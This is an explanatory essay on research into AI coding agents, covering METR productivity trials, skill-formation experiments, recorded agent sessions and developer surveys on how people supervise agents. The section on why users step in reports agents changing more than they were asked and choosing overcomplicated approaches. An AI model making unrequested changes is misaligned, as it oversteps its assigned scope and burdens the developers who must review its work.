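In the spring of 2025, while Karpathy was building MenuGen, METR was paying 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Most of them used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, much as Karpathy did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that they took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected it to cut the time a job took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

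Karpathy's statements about his own speed are the same kind of estimate. He never timed himself building the same program with and without agents, and few other programmers do.

### How METR measured the slowdown

Each programmer first listed real jobs from a project they regularly worked on, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. They had to list the jobs first because somebody with an agent might otherwise pick different jobs, or split one job into three, and appear to get more done.

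The programmers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. METR divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it, after adjusting for difficulty. A job that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, and the programmer would remember it as 80. The economists and machine learning experts METR consulted had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

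With only 16 programmers in the trial, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Even the low end is far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had made, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged their own speed than of exactly how much AI slowed them down.

The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers had worked on them for five years on average and already knew where a change belonged, but fewer than half had used Cursor before. Karpathy also knew where changes belonged in nanochat when he found agents unhelpful on it in October 2025. He later said that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025, so the trial does not contradict him.

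Models have improved greatly since the study, so it provides almost no evidence of how fast people work with the agents of late 2026. But there's no reason to think people have become better at guessing how long a job would have taken without AI.

### The jobs that programmers kept out of the second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Many of the programmers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

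Both intervals include no effect, but METR's main worry was that the study was missing some programmers and jobs. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If he keeps the tenth job out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

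METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, and one participant completed none of the jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. For all these reasons, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to allow for the missing jobs and programmers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, though its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high estimate.

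Running several agents at once also made it hard to time each job. If a programmer starts two agents, works for an hour and finishes both jobs, he could reasonably report either an hour or half an hour for each. A trial that times one job at a time is therefore least reliable for people who program the way Karpathy described to Guo. The trial also started three months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, so much of its data probably comes from models that Karpathy had found inadequate.

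### Three times as fast, but not three times as useful

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) used a cheaper method, a survey of 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

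People can be right about both. AI makes some jobs so quick that people do them for the first time, and those jobs tend to matter less. METR's example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't really need. Karpathy's camera dashboard may be another. If it took him half an hour instead of 16 hours, he built it 32 times as fast, but he might never have spent a weekend on it without AI. He said in January that the larger effect of agents was that he did more, which adds value only to the extent that the extra programs are worth having.

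Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they came from different people doing different work. METR's staff, who know that trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

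So AI was probably speeding up most programmers by early 2026, but probably by less than they thought. The gain must depend heavily on the job. Luu's move of a codebase to Bazel, a tool for building large programs, took months even with agents, according to Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for September 18-27, 2026*. Luu kept having to make decisions and deal with surprises himself.

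### Learning a library with and without AI

In January, Karpathy noticed that he was losing his ability to write code by hand. The best-known experiment on AI and programmers' skills came out the same week, but it tests whether people who use AI learn anything new, which is a slightly different question.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half worked without AI, and the rest could use a sidebar assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and would write the complete answer on request. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

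Anthropic, which supported the research, says the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The time limit may hide some of the speed benefit, because everyone with AI finished within it but four people without AI did not.

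Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
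| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Asking the assistant to explain its code took only four or five minutes longer than accepting it, which seems worthwhile for anyone who will have to maintain it.

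But the groups are tiny, and only two people scored 86%. The participants also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks good questions about concepts may already be better at learning libraries, so telling everyone else to ask the same questions might not raise their scores as much.

The quiz bears on Karpathy's claim that he could still review code he could no longer write. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code and tested reading, debugging and concepts. The gap between the groups was smallest for reading, which fits his view that reading is a separate skill. It was largest for debugging, which a reviewer also needs in order to tell why a line is wrong. The people without AI had run into more errors while working and had fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

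An hour-long test with a new library can't show whether a programmer with two decades of experience forgets what he knows. Participants without AI did better at every level of experience, though, not only among beginners. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but the paper's table shows that more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

Participants also used GPT-4o, an old model by then, through a chat sidebar rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people who have to type a question at least think about the problem as they write it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. But a current agent can give much better explanations than GPT-4o could, if the programmer asks for them.

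Such an experiment is hard to run. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and warnings didn't stop them. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruiting service and check screen recordings.

Two later studies had broadly similar results, though neither repeated the experiment with coding agents. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with the option to request simulated AI help, then without help again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheap.

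*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of the leading university and school competitions. Those competitions don't allow AI, so anyone who qualified must have learned the skill. The study can't prove that AI caused the difference, but it suggests that using AI can hold back a student without harming an expert like Karpathy.

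### How experienced developers direct agents

Karpathy's advice in January was to give an agent success criteria and watch it go. A few months earlier, most professionals weren't working that way. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Two of the 13 had plans of about 70 steps, but they never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wrote a complete plan for a new feature, then told the agent to "do just step 1 now".

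Nine of the developers were working in their own field and reviewed every change carefully. Three others, working on something unfamiliar, let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched its decisions and tested what the program did. Karpathy had done much the same with MenuGen. That makes sense, since reading code is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what good code in that field looks like, but it also means that the unfamiliar code was read less closely.

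In the survey, 28 people said agents were good at following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. Only five thought agents could write code that needed no checking or changes, while 23 thought they couldn't. Three said agents were good at working with old code and 17 disagreed, which supports Osmani's warning that Karpathy's experience may not carry over to old codebases. Huang and colleagues recruited people who were active in AI projects on GitHub, so the respondents were not AI sceptics.

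The developers they watched used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, from before the jump that Karpathy noticed in December. The best evidence about what happened after that jump is a collection of real sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers had agreed to let a program record their work with agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

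In February, agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code in fewer than 20% of sessions. In the most recent months they did so in more than 50% of sessions, and over the whole period in 41%. In another 25%, people wrote all the code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining how a program worked. Baumann and colleagues call the first kind of session vibe coding, but they define it only by who wrote the code, so Karpathy could check every line an agent wrote, ask for many corrections and still count as a vibe coder.

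Many of these programmers did ask for corrections. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, and just as often when the agent wrote all the code. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model labelled the objections. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, a problem Karpathy had complained about in January and that evidently persisted.

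The median turn also lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten ended within a minute and a half. Jobs of 20 or 30 minutes, like Steinberger's or the one that built Karpathy's camera dashboard, were rare even among these early adopters. Many more people had therefore copied Karpathy in letting agents write the code than in handing over whole features and leaving the agents to work unattended.

People also don't usually begin with the detailed specification that Karpathy recommended in April. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task in advance and instead refined their requests as they went.

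Programmers step in less when an agent works on a pull request, a set of proposed changes awaiting approval. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent, 58% of which had no human intervention. The rest had a median of two rounds of intervention. But a pull request without intervention isn't necessarily a success, because its owner may have accepted it unread or abandoned it.

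### The errors that make people step in

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the person asked for (51%). Karpathy had listed wrong assumptions, bloat and unrelated changes among agents' errors in January, so other users were still running into the problems he described months later.

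Wu and colleagues didn't break these answers down by model, and they asked people what they do instead of observing them. They also had to discard most of the 583 submissions, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They first removed submissions with obvious problems, such as failed attention checks, and then removed 251 people who had answered suspiciously fast.

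### Reviewing more code than anyone can read

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. About half said they still carefully reviewed most or all of it. Only 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing, which is surprising given how strongly Luu and Willison argue for verifying code in ways other than reading it.

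Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand. The most demanding task was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. So Willison's exhaustion by 11 a.m. is not unusual, even if few people run four agents at once.

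Of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action, such as deleting data or reading secret files, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reading the finished code would not have saved Yue's emails. People who inspected diffs, though, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without looking closely.

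Data on actual defects is harder to find. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns, before and after each saved change. Changes introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly all the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote it all. At these rates, a 45,000-line program, the length of Karpathy's map, would contain about 21 problems if an agent wrote it and about five if a person did.

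That comparison may be unfair to the agents. The rate for all the changes together was 0.13, barely above the rate for code that people wrote. This is possible only if the fully agent-written changes, which came from 41% of the sessions, contained no more than a few percent of all the lines, so the human changes must have been very large in total. If many of those human lines were data or documentation, which rarely trigger a warning, the human rate would be misleadingly low. Semgrep also flags suspicious patterns without proving that an attacker could use them.

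In the same data, about 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a saved change, and people threw away the rest. In an earlier release, with about 6,000 sessions, the share was 44%. Better models or different users could explain the increase. The share was higher, at 65%, when agents wrote everything, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

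Some programmers have stopped trying to read all the code. Van Eyck describes Lauren Tan, who ships around 2,000 pull requests a month. A full-time reviewer working 160 hours a month would have less than five minutes for each. Tan's system therefore has to produce both the code and evidence that it works, and Tan steps in only where it matters most. Whether this is safe depends on how reliable the evidence is, as Luu's fake video showed.

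### How common this had become by autumn 2026

Agents opened more pull requests on GitHub than people did in August 2026, after a ninefold increase in eight months. The figures come from an industry report that Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, presented in the autumn. They are taken here from Van Eyck's (2026) summary in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*.

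Other counts are much lower. Amplifying's *Languages* finds a visible sign of an agent on 19.4% of pull requests across 32 programming languages, ranging from 9% for Java to 30.6% for Swift, used mainly for Apple devices. This count misses agents that work from a terminal under the developer's own name, so the true share must be higher by an unknown amount. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports that agents open or add changes to nearly half of the pull requests at the companies that use AI most. The three figures measure different things, and Orosz's is probably a poor guide to an ordinary company.

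Pull requests also vary in size, and agents can open many small ones. Surveys avoid this problem. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 37% of respondents used agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40%. The site's larger annual survey, with more than 30,000 responses, came out in October. Van Eyck reports that 55% of developers in that survey use AI for at least two hours a day. Our World in Data warns that these surveys do not use random samples, and that Stack Overflow changed its main question about AI in 2026, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

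Two hours with AI could still mean autocomplete and a chat window. Van Eyck also cites a report that puts the median company's spending on AI at $12 per seat, presumably each month. Steinberger was paying about $1,000 a month for his subscriptions. A programmer with a $12 budget can't run several agents all day, so Karpathy's way of working must still have been unusual in the autumn, even though using agents was not.

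Regular users of agents also do some work themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% sometimes worked without an agent because working by hand was faster or easier, and 51% did so because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.
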